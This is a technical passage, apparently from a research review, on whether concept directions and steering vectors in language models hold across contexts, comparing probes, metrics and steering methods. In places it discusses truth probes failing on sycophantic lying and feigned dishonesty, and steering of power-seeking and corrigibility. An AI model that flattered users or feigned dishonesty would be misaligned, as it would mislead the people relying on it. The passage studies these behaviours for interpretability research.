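Gemma's answers changed along with the probe readings. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on chakra questions and from 86.4% to 36.4% on consciousness questions, while its accuracy on general facts was still 95% after both conversations. A probe that reads what the model currently treats as true should change its reading in such a case.

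Several controls suggest that the role the model is playing drives the change:

- When Gemma produced its own side of the consciousness conversation, the readings changed in much the same way as in the replay.
- In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed.
- Science fiction stories about similar subjects had a much weaker effect.
- After the chakra conversation, one exchange in which the model criticized its earlier replies moved the readings part of the way back.

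The reversals appeared at every layer where the probe worked, starting about a third of the way through the model. They were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion one. Lampinen and colleagues also reproduced the opposite-day result in Qwen3 14B, but that model got too many of the harder questions wrong to be used in the other tests.

The exchange in which the model criticized itself also lowered the margin on generic questions, although the model still answered about 95% of them correctly. The concept direction may have turned, or the factual and non-factual states may only have moved closer together.

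A varying metric can't explain the reversed readings, because reading a probe doesn't involve a metric.

### When the same push has the opposite effect

In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues steered the hidden state just before the answer along a direction that predicts whether the correct answer is "yes". With no earlier conversation, this made Gemma more likely to answer "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer "no" to chakra questions. After the consciousness conversation, the effect on consciousness questions was about the same as with no earlier conversation.

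Here the effect on the output varied. For a small steering vector v, the change in the log-odds of "yes" is q·v, where q = Jᵀβ is the pulled-back probe. This expression doesn't contain H, so a change in H can't reverse the effect. Choosing the wrong metric can't reverse it either. If someone converts the correct probe q into a steering vector with any positive definite matrix M, the change in log-odds is

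qᵀM⁻¹q,

which is always positive. For a small step to have the opposite effect, q itself must change, and only the Jacobian J can change it. (A large step could also reverse its effect because later layers are nonlinear.)

The pullback metric G = JᵀHJ also depends on J, so a reversed effect and a varying metric may have the same cause. But v and −v have the same length under any metric, so even if we measured G perfectly in both contexts, we couldn't tell from it that the effect had reversed.

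### Measuring the angle of a turn

To detect whether a direction turns between contexts, one has to find it separately in each. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) did this in *How Context Shapes Truth* with four chat models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. They instructed the model to support or refute each statement, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. They defined the statement's truth vector as the hidden state for the true completion minus the hidden state for the false one, and measured the angle between the vector found with the passage and the one found without it.

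In early layers the two vectors were nearly perpendicular. The angle between them was smallest in the middle layers, around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, and then either stayed the same or grew again. The average angle never reached zero, and it was consistently larger for passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training than for passages that agreed with it.

The angle doesn't depend on which statements are true. The truth vector is the "support" state minus the "refute" state for a true statement, and the reverse for a false one. Changing the label reverses both vectors and leaves the angle between them the same. The experiment therefore measures how a passage rotates the difference between supporting and refuting a statement. That difference may not be the same as truth, so the result is weaker evidence that truth directions rotate than it first appears.

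The angle also reflects differences between prompts that are unrelated to the concept. Suppose each vector is the sum of a fixed concept component and a prompt-specific component of equal length, which is perpendicular to the first and unrelated across prompts. Two such vectors form an angle of about 60 degrees, even though the concept direction is the same in both. Adarsh and colleagues averaged the angles, whereas averaging the vectors over many statements before measuring the angle would remove much of this effect.

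Comparing the angles for the two kinds of passage is more informative, because both include this effect. However, the contradicting passages were also longer, averaging 82 words against 51 for the other kind. The early layers may not have a clear truth direction that could turn, since probes for truth usually had low accuracy there.

A varying metric could produce a turn like this. Suppose a concept has a global probe β, and its natural variation follows H(λ)⁻¹β, the direction of the shortest step under the metric that changes the probe's output by a given amount. Then its steering vector turns as the metric changes, as it did in the fourteen-word model. But a model need not arrange its hidden states this way, and testing the idea would require measuring the metric in the same contexts.

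The angle is also Euclidean, so it depends on the choice of coordinates. Only an angle of zero stays the same under every linear change of coordinates.

### Failures that look like a turn

A fitted direction can also differ between contexts because the concept has more than one dimension. Bürger and colleagues (2024), cited by Adarsh and colleagues, found that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace and used this to explain why probes fail on negated statements. Suppose true statements differ from false ones by (1, 1) when they are affirmative and by (1, −1) when they contain "not". Directions fitted to the two kinds of statement are 90 degrees apart, yet the probe (1, 0) scores true statements higher in both cases. A global probe can therefore exist even when probes fitted to each kind of statement fail to transfer.

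Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a real case of this in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe worked well on the other kinds, but the probes did barely better than guessing on sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user, and on prompts that told the model to pretend to be dishonest. There, they ranked a true example above a false one about 55% of the time. But a single probe trained on all the domains together worked well on each of them.

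A poor probe can thus make a direction seem to change even when a better probe would work in every context. Lampinen and colleagues saw something similar with contrast-consistent search, which finds probes without using labels. After the long conversations, its probes often did worse than chance even on generic questions, where the supervised probe still worked. The supervised probe might also improve if its training data included long role-play conversations. If the improved probe still classified factual answers about chakras as factual, the model would have kept the information about which answers are factual in another direction while its own answers changed.

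Ying and colleagues also compared two ways of measuring the angle between probes A and B. The Euclidean cosine explained 56% of the variation in how well one probe worked on another's domain. A cosine weighted by Σ, the covariance of the hidden states in the test data, explained 98%:

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

where w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports the same advantage in eight combinations of model, layer and concept domain.

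The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data, so it stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates. Part of its success is automatic, because the probes were nearly perfect on their own domains, and any other probe whose readings correlate closely with theirs must do well there too. Still, the comparison shows that the Euclidean angle between two probes is a poor guide to whether they detect the same thing. Σ describes where the hidden states lie rather than how the output responds to a step, so this result isn't evidence for a varying Fisher metric.

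Steering with directions specific to one domain made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering with the domain-general direction made it slightly worse. A probe that detects truth in every domain may therefore fail as a steering vector. Ying and colleagues obtained these directions from probes, so the problem could lie in converting a probe into a vector, a step that does depend on the metric.

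### Offsets that stay parallel

The best evidence for stable directions concerns everyday objects. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA3-70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and recorded the hidden state from which it predicts the matching word ("moon"). Before each description, they placed a list of other descriptions paired with their words, and they varied the length of this list.

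They then computed a parallelism score between pairs of contexts. For each pair of concepts, they took the vector from one concept to the other in both contexts and found the cosine between the two vectors. The score is the average of these cosines over all pairs of concepts. The score between a context with one example and a context with 120 was 0.840, the cosine of about 33 degrees. Between 24 examples and 120, it was 0.974, the cosine of about 13 degrees.

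This is the right kind of test for a global direction. If a context adds the same vector to every concept, the hidden states move, but the differences between them and the score stay the same. The test also doesn't require a constant metric, so if the offsets are this stable, they are an example of the compatibility that the first view claims.

However, the contexts were all very similar lists of descriptions and words. The longer lists probably helped mainly by making the task clear. Switching from a physics lesson to a role play might change the offsets much more. Object concepts may also be more stable across contexts than truth or sycophancy.

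Euclidean cosine can also be high when two offsets differ in an important way. The offsets (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, although the second coordinate has reversed. If we divide the first coordinate of every hidden state by 10 and multiply the next weights applied to it by 10, the model's predictions stay the same but the cosine falls to zero. A few coordinates with large variation could similarly keep the cosine high in a real model, so a score of 0.974 doesn't guarantee that every concept's direction is stable.

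### Concepts that move differently

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) argue against treating concepts as fixed vectors. They measured how the representations of about 1,000 words moved when the context changed from a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept", to one about something specific, such as the feelings the word evokes. Each word moved in its own direction, and the first principal component explained only 7–15% of the variance in these displacements. More concrete words deviated less from the average direction.

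The displacements still had a lot in common. The mean squared angle between a word's displacement and the average direction was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, which corresponds to a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees. Random directions would give about 90 degrees. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average displacement first, so the low percentages are compatible with a large shift that all words share.

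Words can also move between contexts without turning a concept's direction much. The offset between two words changes by the difference between their displacements. If that difference is small compared with the offset, the direction barely turns, even if no single vector describes every displacement. Hu and colleagues don't compare the difference with the offset, so their analysis leaves open whether directions are stable.

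The "shared geometry" of the title refers to similarities between models. Hu and colleagues used the similarities between words' displacements in Qwen2.5-7B to predict how other words would move in Llama, Ministral and Gemma models, and did clearly better than chance. Context can change concepts in similar ways in two models even if neither has a direction that works in every context, so this result, like Picozzi's finding that output geometry is shared, doesn't show that such directions exist.

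We also can't tell from the displacements whether the metric varies. They are differences between hidden states, and a model with a constant metric could still move each word in a different direction.

### One vector with uneven effects

Early work on steering mostly reported average effects across inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on individual inputs from 40 datasets of two-option questions about a model's behavior. They computed each steering vector as the average hidden state for answers that show the behavior minus the average for answers that don't. For several datasets, the vector made the desired answer less likely on almost half the inputs. Vectors usually transferred to prompts with different instructions, but they worked less well on average.

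In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the inputs, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

We should expect the 50% figure from a vector that contains no information about the behavior. In each dataset, option A shows the behavior in some questions and option B does in others, so a vector that always pushes the model toward A helps on half of a balanced dataset and hurts on the other half. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters and the yes/no answers in their training data, but still found that vectors often worked better when the desired answer was a particular letter, or "yes" instead of "no". These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others.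 So some of the failures probably come from a poor steering vector rather than from a change in the behavior's direction across contexts.

Both studies measured changes in logits, so H can't explain why the logits moved the wrong way on some inputs. If the vector does represent the behavior, the later layers must respond to it differently on different inputs. Those differences would also change the pullback metric, but the metric wouldn't cause the logits to move the wrong way.

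Braun and colleagues found that steering was more reliable when the differences between the two answers' hidden states pointed in similar directions across examples. Braun's later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), concludes that a single vector is too simple for behaviors that the model represents nonlinearly. Too little training data probably does not explain the failures, since vectors computed from different random samples of 200 to 500 examples had cosine similarities above 0.99. But the differences could also be scattered because the behavior has several linear dimensions or because the dataset mixes several behaviors.

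They also computed vectors for the same behavior from seven kinds of prompt. The cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors steered about equally well on average. Vectors with a low cosine can have the same effect if they share the component that matters for the behavior. For example, (1, 3.6, 0) and (1, 0, 3.6) have a cosine of 0.07 but the same effect on a concept that depends only on the first coordinate. Some of the difference also came from recording hidden states at different tokens, before the answer for some prompts and at the answer for others. The low cosines are therefore weak evidence that the behavior's direction changes with the prompt.

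### The cylindrical hypothesis

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that steering can be uneven even if every concept keeps its direction. They assume that concepts have fixed directions but that these directions overlap, since a space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular ones.

Gao and colleagues define the axis of the cylinder as the difference between the hidden states of a prompt and a fluent answer that expresses the target concept. They treat this difference as a sum of concept vectors, so the parts of those vectors perpendicular to the axis must cancel out. An ordinary steering vector, averaged over many examples, rarely points exactly along the axis for a given prompt. Its perpendicular part helps express the target concept if it contains more of that concept than of all the others combined.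 Otherwise, it delays or suppresses the concept. The perpendicular directions that help are called sensitive sectors.

We can't tell where these sectors are from the axis alone. In two dimensions with concept directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the difference (1, 1) could be one unit of the third concept or one unit of each of the other two. The same steering vector could then help on one prompt and hinder on another, even if both prompts had the same axis.

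Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts with Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. In one test they gradually removed the sideways part of the steering vector. As they had predicted, it then took a higher steering strength both to make the concept appear and to make the text incoherent. But removing part of a vector also shortens it, so unless its length is restored, almost any theory would predict the same result.

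They also optimized steering vectors for individual prompts and mapped how the loss changed around the axis. Some sideways directions lowered the loss and others raised it, and the pattern stayed much the same along the axis. This fits the hypothesis, but wherever the loss gradient isn't parallel to the axis, small sideways steps will lower the loss on one side and raise it on the other. Sectors that lower or raise the loss would therefore appear even without any overlap between concepts.

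Overlapping directions alone don't make steering uneven, because adding one vector would have the same effect on every prompt if the output responded to each concept in the same way everywhere. The differences must come from where each prompt starts or from how the model responds there. Gao and colleagues recorded the strength at which a concept first appears in the generated text, which depends on probabilities as well as logits. A varying metric could therefore plausibly explain part of this variation, since the same change in log-odds can change a probability a lot in one context and hardly at all in another.

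In their last test, Gao and colleagues checked whether prompts with similar axes respond similarly to steering. For pairs of prompts, the cosine between the axes had almost no correlation (−0.034) with the difference in the steering strength needed. They take this as evidence that the axis doesn't determine the sensitive sectors. A varying metric would also produce a weak correlation, because two prompts can have the same axis but different sensitivity to a step along it. The correlation would also be weak if coordinates that have little effect on the output dominated the Euclidean cosine.

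## Whether a position-dependent correction improves steering

If changes in the metric matter in practice, a method that measures the metric at each hidden state should steer better than one that adds the same vector everywhere, meaning that it changes everything else less for the same change in the concept. The methods need to be compared at the same change in the concept because any method does less damage when it steers less, as happened with the Euclidean penalty tested by Entesari and colleagues.

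Researchers use a ratio of word probabilities to match how much each method changes the concept. When steering verbs from the base form to the third person, they divide the total probability of third-person words such as "maintains" and "runs" by the total for both forms. They steer until this concept probability reaches a target such as 0.9, then measure what else has changed.

### Measuring off-target change

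Park, Nief and colleagues use three measures:

- The total probability of the concept's word pairs, which should stay constant.
- The KL divergence between the off-target distributions before and after steering, counting "maintain" and "maintains" as one item.
- The change in each item's 1/rank, weighted by its original probability. This catches changes of order near the top that the divergence may barely register.

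Wang and colleagues use a narrower measure for their method, FishBack. They drop all the concept's words, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and compute the KL divergence between the results before and after steering. This can miss serious damage, as an invented example shows.

| Item | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| "maintain" or "maintains" | 60% | 10% |
| "operate" or "operates" | 20% | 10% |
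| "to" | 10% | 40% |
| "the" | 10% | 40% |

The total probability of the word pairs falls from 80% to 20%, and Park, Nief and colleagues' off-target divergence is 0.94 nats. The narrower measure is zero because "to" and "the" are equally likely both before and after.

Wang and colleagues argue that their measure captures most of the off-target change when the concept's words have only a small share of the probability, and they state that this holds in their test contexts. But they accepted a context only if the three most likely next tokens all belonged to the concept's pairs and together had at least 70% of the probability, so the part they report has a weight of at most 30% in their breakdown of the off-target divergence. Their results are still informative, but they cover only part of the off-target change.

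### Dual steering at the final layer

Park, Nief and colleagues tested dual steering on the language model Gemma-3-4B and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions with images. In MetaCLIP-2, the caption's vector serves as λ and each image has a vector γ, so the softmax gives each image a probability. The language concepts were three changes of verb form and the change from English to French. The image concepts included yellow to green in drawings of coloured shapes and carrot to broccoli in photographs.

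In practice, dual steering moves λ in small steps. At each step it solves

(H + αI)v = β

and then moves λ a fixed distance along v before recomputing H. The damping term αI, needed where H has no usable inverse, also bends the path. The change in φ, the average unembedding vector, lines up less well with β at the start than after the first few steps, once the prediction has become less certain.

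The baseline adds the probe β itself to λ. Both methods brought the concept probability close to 1, but dual steering did better overall on all three measures. After the words "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", adding the probe moved much of the probability to the unrelated word "to" partway through steering. Dual steering moved it from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". When the task was to turn a cat into a dog, adding the probe produced a top result showing both animals at intermediate steps.

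The choice of probe strongly affected the baseline. Park, Nief and colleagues tried two probes, the average difference between the two classes' λ's and the average difference between their φ's. With the λ probe, steering with one fixed vector in all contexts often kept the off-target divergence low.

This exception matters more for global directions than the average result does. The difference in λ is a proper steering vector, but adding the difference in φ to λ mixes two types of object, which is the mismatch that dual steering corrects. Part of dual steering's advantage therefore comes from being compared with a baseline that makes this mistake.

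But the test contexts may have favored the fixed vector. Park, Nief and colleagues used the same 70% rule for Gemma, and a fixed vector leaks least when the concept's pairs already have most of the probability.

### FishBack at earlier layers

Wang and colleagues tested three verb concepts (third person, progressive and past tense) at several layers of GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They steered each context to concept probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and compared two methods only where both reached the target.

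Five of the competing methods use fixed directions. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the difference between two class means, and ActAdd adds the difference between a single pair of prompts. Inference-time intervention (ITI), ReFT and Representation Surgery get their directions from probes or by fitting. A sixth method, an ablation, runs FishBack with the identity matrix in place of G, so it steers along the pulled-back probe q = Jᵀβ. The table gives the median ratio of each method's off-target divergence to FishBack's, excluding the deepest layers tested in the two larger models.

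| Method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| ITI | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| FishBack with the identity metric | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

FishBack did better than every competitor in the median case, but its margin over CAA was modest, and CAA did better in about 30% of cases on each model. CAA's single vector per layer, which is the same in every context, was thus often as good as a direction computed for each context.

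The rows cannot be compared with one another because each covers only the cases that both methods completed. ActAdd reached 13% of its targets at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small. On Qwen3-8B, the identity version reached 36% of targets at the early layer and 23% at the middle one, while FishBack reached 75% and 68%. The ratio of 2.45 is therefore based on a minority of cases.

At the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, the advantage over the identity metric was no longer significant. Wang and colleagues argue that correcting for the metric helps less there because the ratio between its largest and smallest retained eigenvalues is smaller than at the early layer, by a factor of 3 in Llama and 40 in Qwen.

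The way Wang and colleagues apply the correction suggests a further explanation. The direction G⁻¹q, computed with damping, can have such a small component along q that reaching a target takes impractically large steps. They therefore rescale the part perpendicular to q so that the final direction has a fixed cosine c with q, 0.3 on GPT-2 Small and 0.5 on the larger models.

This rescaling can turn the step too far. Suppose we scale every step so that it changes the probe's reading by the same amount. Let q̂ be the unit vector along q and u the perpendicular unit vector in which the correction points. Then

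- the identity step is q̂,
- the solved step is q̂ + su, where s is the tangent of its angle with q,
- the applied step is q̂ + ku, where k = √(1 − c²)/c.

If the solved step is optimal, the extra KL divergence of any other step is half the squared Fisher length of its difference from the solved step. The identity step and the applied step both differ from the solved step along u, so their extra divergences are proportional to s² and (k − s)², respectively. The applied step is better only if s is greater than k/2, which requires the cosine between q and the solved direction to be below 0.53 on GPT-2 Small and below 0.76 on the larger models.

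| Model and layer | Median cosine between q and the solved direction | Break-even cosine | Significant comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 3 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 10 of 16 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 14 of 16 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 9 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 16 of 18 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 11 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 18 of 18 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 8 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 15 of 17 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 10 of 18 |
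| Llama-3-8B, layer 24 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 1 of 18 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 6 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 15 of 18 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 18 of 18 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 27 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 2 of 18 |

The last column counts comparisons with all six competitors across the three concepts. The advantage vanished only at the two layers where the median cosine is above break-even. Overshooting can't fully explain the results, since Qwen's middle layer is at break-even and FishBack still won every comparison there. The calculation also uses medians, treats the damped solution as optimal and applies only to small steps. But it suggests a smaller correction might still help at the deepest layers, so the lack of a gain there is only weak evidence that the metric doesn't matter.

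Wang and colleagues also tried H, the final-layer metric, at the earlier layers without the Jacobian. H changes with every prediction, so this correction is position-dependent too. It did not reliably improve on the identity metric in the larger models, and it did worse at three of the four layers tested in GPT-2 Small. Position dependence alone therefore does not make a correction useful.

### Why beating the identity metric is not enough

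Dual steering and FishBack both compare a local metric with the identity. A gain over the identity could come entirely from anisotropy, which a metric can have even if it is the same in every context.

Suppose the metric is diag(0.07, 1) everywhere and the probe is (1, 1). Steering along the probe's own weights then causes 4.1 times as much KL divergence as the best step. Because the metric is the same everywhere, a method that measured it once would get the full benefit, and measuring it again in each context would add nothing. Conversely, if the metric were always a multiple of the identity, a local method would gain nothing, even if that multiple varied a hundredfold between contexts.

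For small steps, steering with G minimizes the total divergence by construction, so an experiment can only show how large the gain is and whether it persists for longer steps.

Picozzi's reusable steering vectors had side effects 3 to 6 times smaller than those of Euclidean steering. This suggests that one averaged metric can provide a gain of similar size, although the models, concepts and measures were different. These studies compare either an averaged or a local metric with the identity, but none compares the two directly.

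Of the methods in FishBack's table, CAA may come closest to using a fixed metric. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to fit a probe, sets the probe's weights to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₀ and μ₁ are the class means and Σ is the covariance of the hidden states within each class. Multiplying those weights by Σ gives μ₁ − μ₀, which is the CAA vector, so CAA is equivalent to converting this probe with the fixed metric Σ⁻¹. That could explain why CAA was usually the strongest of the fixed baselines, but it is only a suggestion. Wang and colleagues caution that almost any steering direction can be written as M⁻¹q for some choice of M and q. Σ⁻¹ is also not an averaged Fisher metric, because Σ describes the data and not the output's response.

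### The missing experiment

Four versions of the same steering method, differing only in the metric, would separate these explanations.

| Metric | When to compute it | What a gain over the previous row would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Never | |
| Averaged | Once, on a separate set of contexts | Contexts share a common anisotropy |
| Frozen | Once per context, at the starting state | The metric differs usefully between contexts |
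| Local | At every step | The metric changes usefully along the steering path |

The step from averaged to frozen matters most for global directions. FishBack's runs on the larger models come close to the frozen version, because they keep each context's Jacobian fixed along the path while updating H and q. They still beat the identity metric, so the gain doesn't depend on following changes in the Jacobian during steering. But each context had its own Jacobian, so the runs don't show whether all contexts could have shared one.

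The fourteen-word model shows how the results could turn out when we again start at λ = (1, 1) and raise λ₁ to 2.

| Metric | Steering direction | KL divergence above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | (1, 0) | 22% |
| Averaged over all four positions (±1, ±1) | (1, 0) | 22% |
| Averaged over (1, 1) and (−1, −1) only | (1, −0.41) | 0.9% |
| Frozen at (1, 1) | (1, −0.41) | 0.9% |
| Local | Curved path to about (2, 0.65) | 0% |

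An averaged metric can therefore be as good as a frozen one or no better than the identity, depending on which contexts go into the average. A fair test would average over a wide range of text and steer in contexts that the average didn't include. The existing test sets are narrow. Wang and colleagues scanned between 57,000 and 166,000 text sequences per concept to find 500 contexts for GPT-2 Small that met the 70% rule. The metric probably varies less across such contexts than across ordinary text, so results for an average taken over them would overstate how well averaging works in general.

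All four versions also have to use the same probe. At the final layer this is easy, because a single β can serve every context, and the test needs no Jacobians. At an earlier layer, all four versions should convert the same local probe q. Because q changes with context, the steering vector does too, even with an averaged metric. A fifth version would therefore test a global vector, E[G]⁻¹E[q], which averages both the probe and the metric.

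Two smaller choices could bias the result. Damping adds a multiple of the identity to every metric, so its strength should scale with each metric's eigenvalues. Fixing the cosine with q, as FishBack does, would give every corrected direction the same angle to q whether or not that angle was right, and would make the differences the test is meant to find harder to detect.

For small steps, the penalty for averaging can be calculated without steering the model. If the steering vector is Ḡ⁻¹q, where Ḡ is the average of Wang and colleagues' 100 exact metrics for a layer of GPT-2 Small, their formula gives the penalty in each context for using the average metric. A median penalty near 1 would support the second view, that one metric is enough. A median near the penalty for using the identity would mean that averaging destroys most of the useful information. No published study appears to have made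 either this calculation or the full comparison.

### Steering along curved surfaces

Three other methods replace the straight line with a curve or a learned path. Hidden states can lie on a curve even if the output metric is constant, so such results don't establish that the metric varies, although people sometimes cite them as evidence that it does. Hidden states can also lie on a straight line along which the metric varies, like the first axis of the four-word model.

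Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the hidden states at layer 28 for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve is a loop for weekdays and months, and open for letters and ages. To steer from one answer to another, they replaced the hidden state with successive points on the curve. As a baseline, they used points on the straight line between the two answers' averages.

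They then measured how natural the outputs were along each path by fitting a second curve to the model's ordinary output distributions and averaging the steered outputs' distances from it. The distance between distributions p and r is −log Σ√(pᵢrᵢ).

| Task | Distance from natural outputs, along the curve | Distance from natural outputs, along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
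| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Along the curve, probability passed from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, while along the straight line it jumped between non-adjacent days. The curve was better by this measure, with distances 2.8 times smaller on average.

This test differs from the one for dual steering and FishBack because both paths end at the same average hidden state, so the two methods differ only on the way there. The criteria can also conflict. A half-and-half mixture of Monday and Thursday counts as unnatural here, but someone who wants to turn Monday into Thursday without affecting other words might prefer it to an answer of Tuesday. Weekdays and months form loops, which a straight line has to leave, so their results are weak evidence about concepts such as gender or tense, for which a single direction is at least plausible.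 The results for letters and ages are more relevant because those concepts run from one end to the other, as a linear feature would.

Wurgaft and colleagues describe their method using a metric that makes steps shorter where hidden states are common and longer where they are rare. At each point, this metric is a multiple of the identity. It curves the shortest paths between distant points, but for a small step it converts a probe into the same direction as the Euclidean metric does. The pullback metric can change that direction, which is the effect that matters for global steering vectors.

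They do provide some evidence that the two geometries are related. They searched for hidden states whose outputs would follow the curve of natural outputs, without using the curve of hidden states in the search. The resulting paths were closer to the hidden-state curve than straight lines were, with R² values of 0.47 to 0.78 against 0.23 to 0.42. So in these tasks, the way the output responds to changes in the hidden state leads back to the region where the data lie. That doesn't show how much the metric varies, because a constant metric could also produce a curved path if the natural outputs form a curve.

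Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, come closer to a varying output metric. They trained an encoder, a small network that maps hidden states to new coordinates, so that distances in those coordinates match distances between the model's output distributions. They used the encoder's Jacobian to approximate the pullback metric with little compute, and steered along the shortest paths under that approximation. On the same four tasks, the outputs were more natural than the baselines' by a factor of 12 for weekdays and 2.4 for months, but less natural for letters and ages. The probability of the target answer at the end of the path was 1.4 to 5.7 times that of the better baseline.

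The improvement may not come from the metric. The new method replaced all 4,096 numbers of the hidden state, while the baselines changed only a 64-dimensional part and kept the rest from the original prompt. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal. When they tried 22 variants of the encoder within the 64 dimensions, the advantage did not appear.

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) transform hidden states into coordinates that include products of the original coordinates, add a fixed vector there and transform back. The direction and length of the resulting step in the original space depend on the hidden state. They compared this method with adding the difference between class means, using Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini.

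On two-option questions about behaviours such as power-seeking, the curved method changed the answers more than the straight line did in seven of eight comparisons. For power-seeking in Llama, it raised the probability of the matching answer by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for the straight line. On open-ended writing with traits such as humour and rudeness, it won three of eight comparisons, lost four and tied one. These figures are the largest effects each method achieved. They don't measure side effects at an equal change in the concept, so they can't establish which method does less damage.

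Raval and colleagues also found that the hidden-state space is distorted, meaning that paths through the data are often longer than straight lines. They estimated this without using the model's outputs, so it is evidence about the shape of the data. To explain why their method works, they divided the hidden states for one behaviour, corrigibility in Llama, into clusters and computed a steering vector for each. These vectors differed substantially from the global one. Yet corrigibility in Llama was the one behaviour on which the global vector did better than their method, with 21 percentage points against 17. Steering vectors can therefore differ between regions even where a single global vector works at least as well as a method that adapts.
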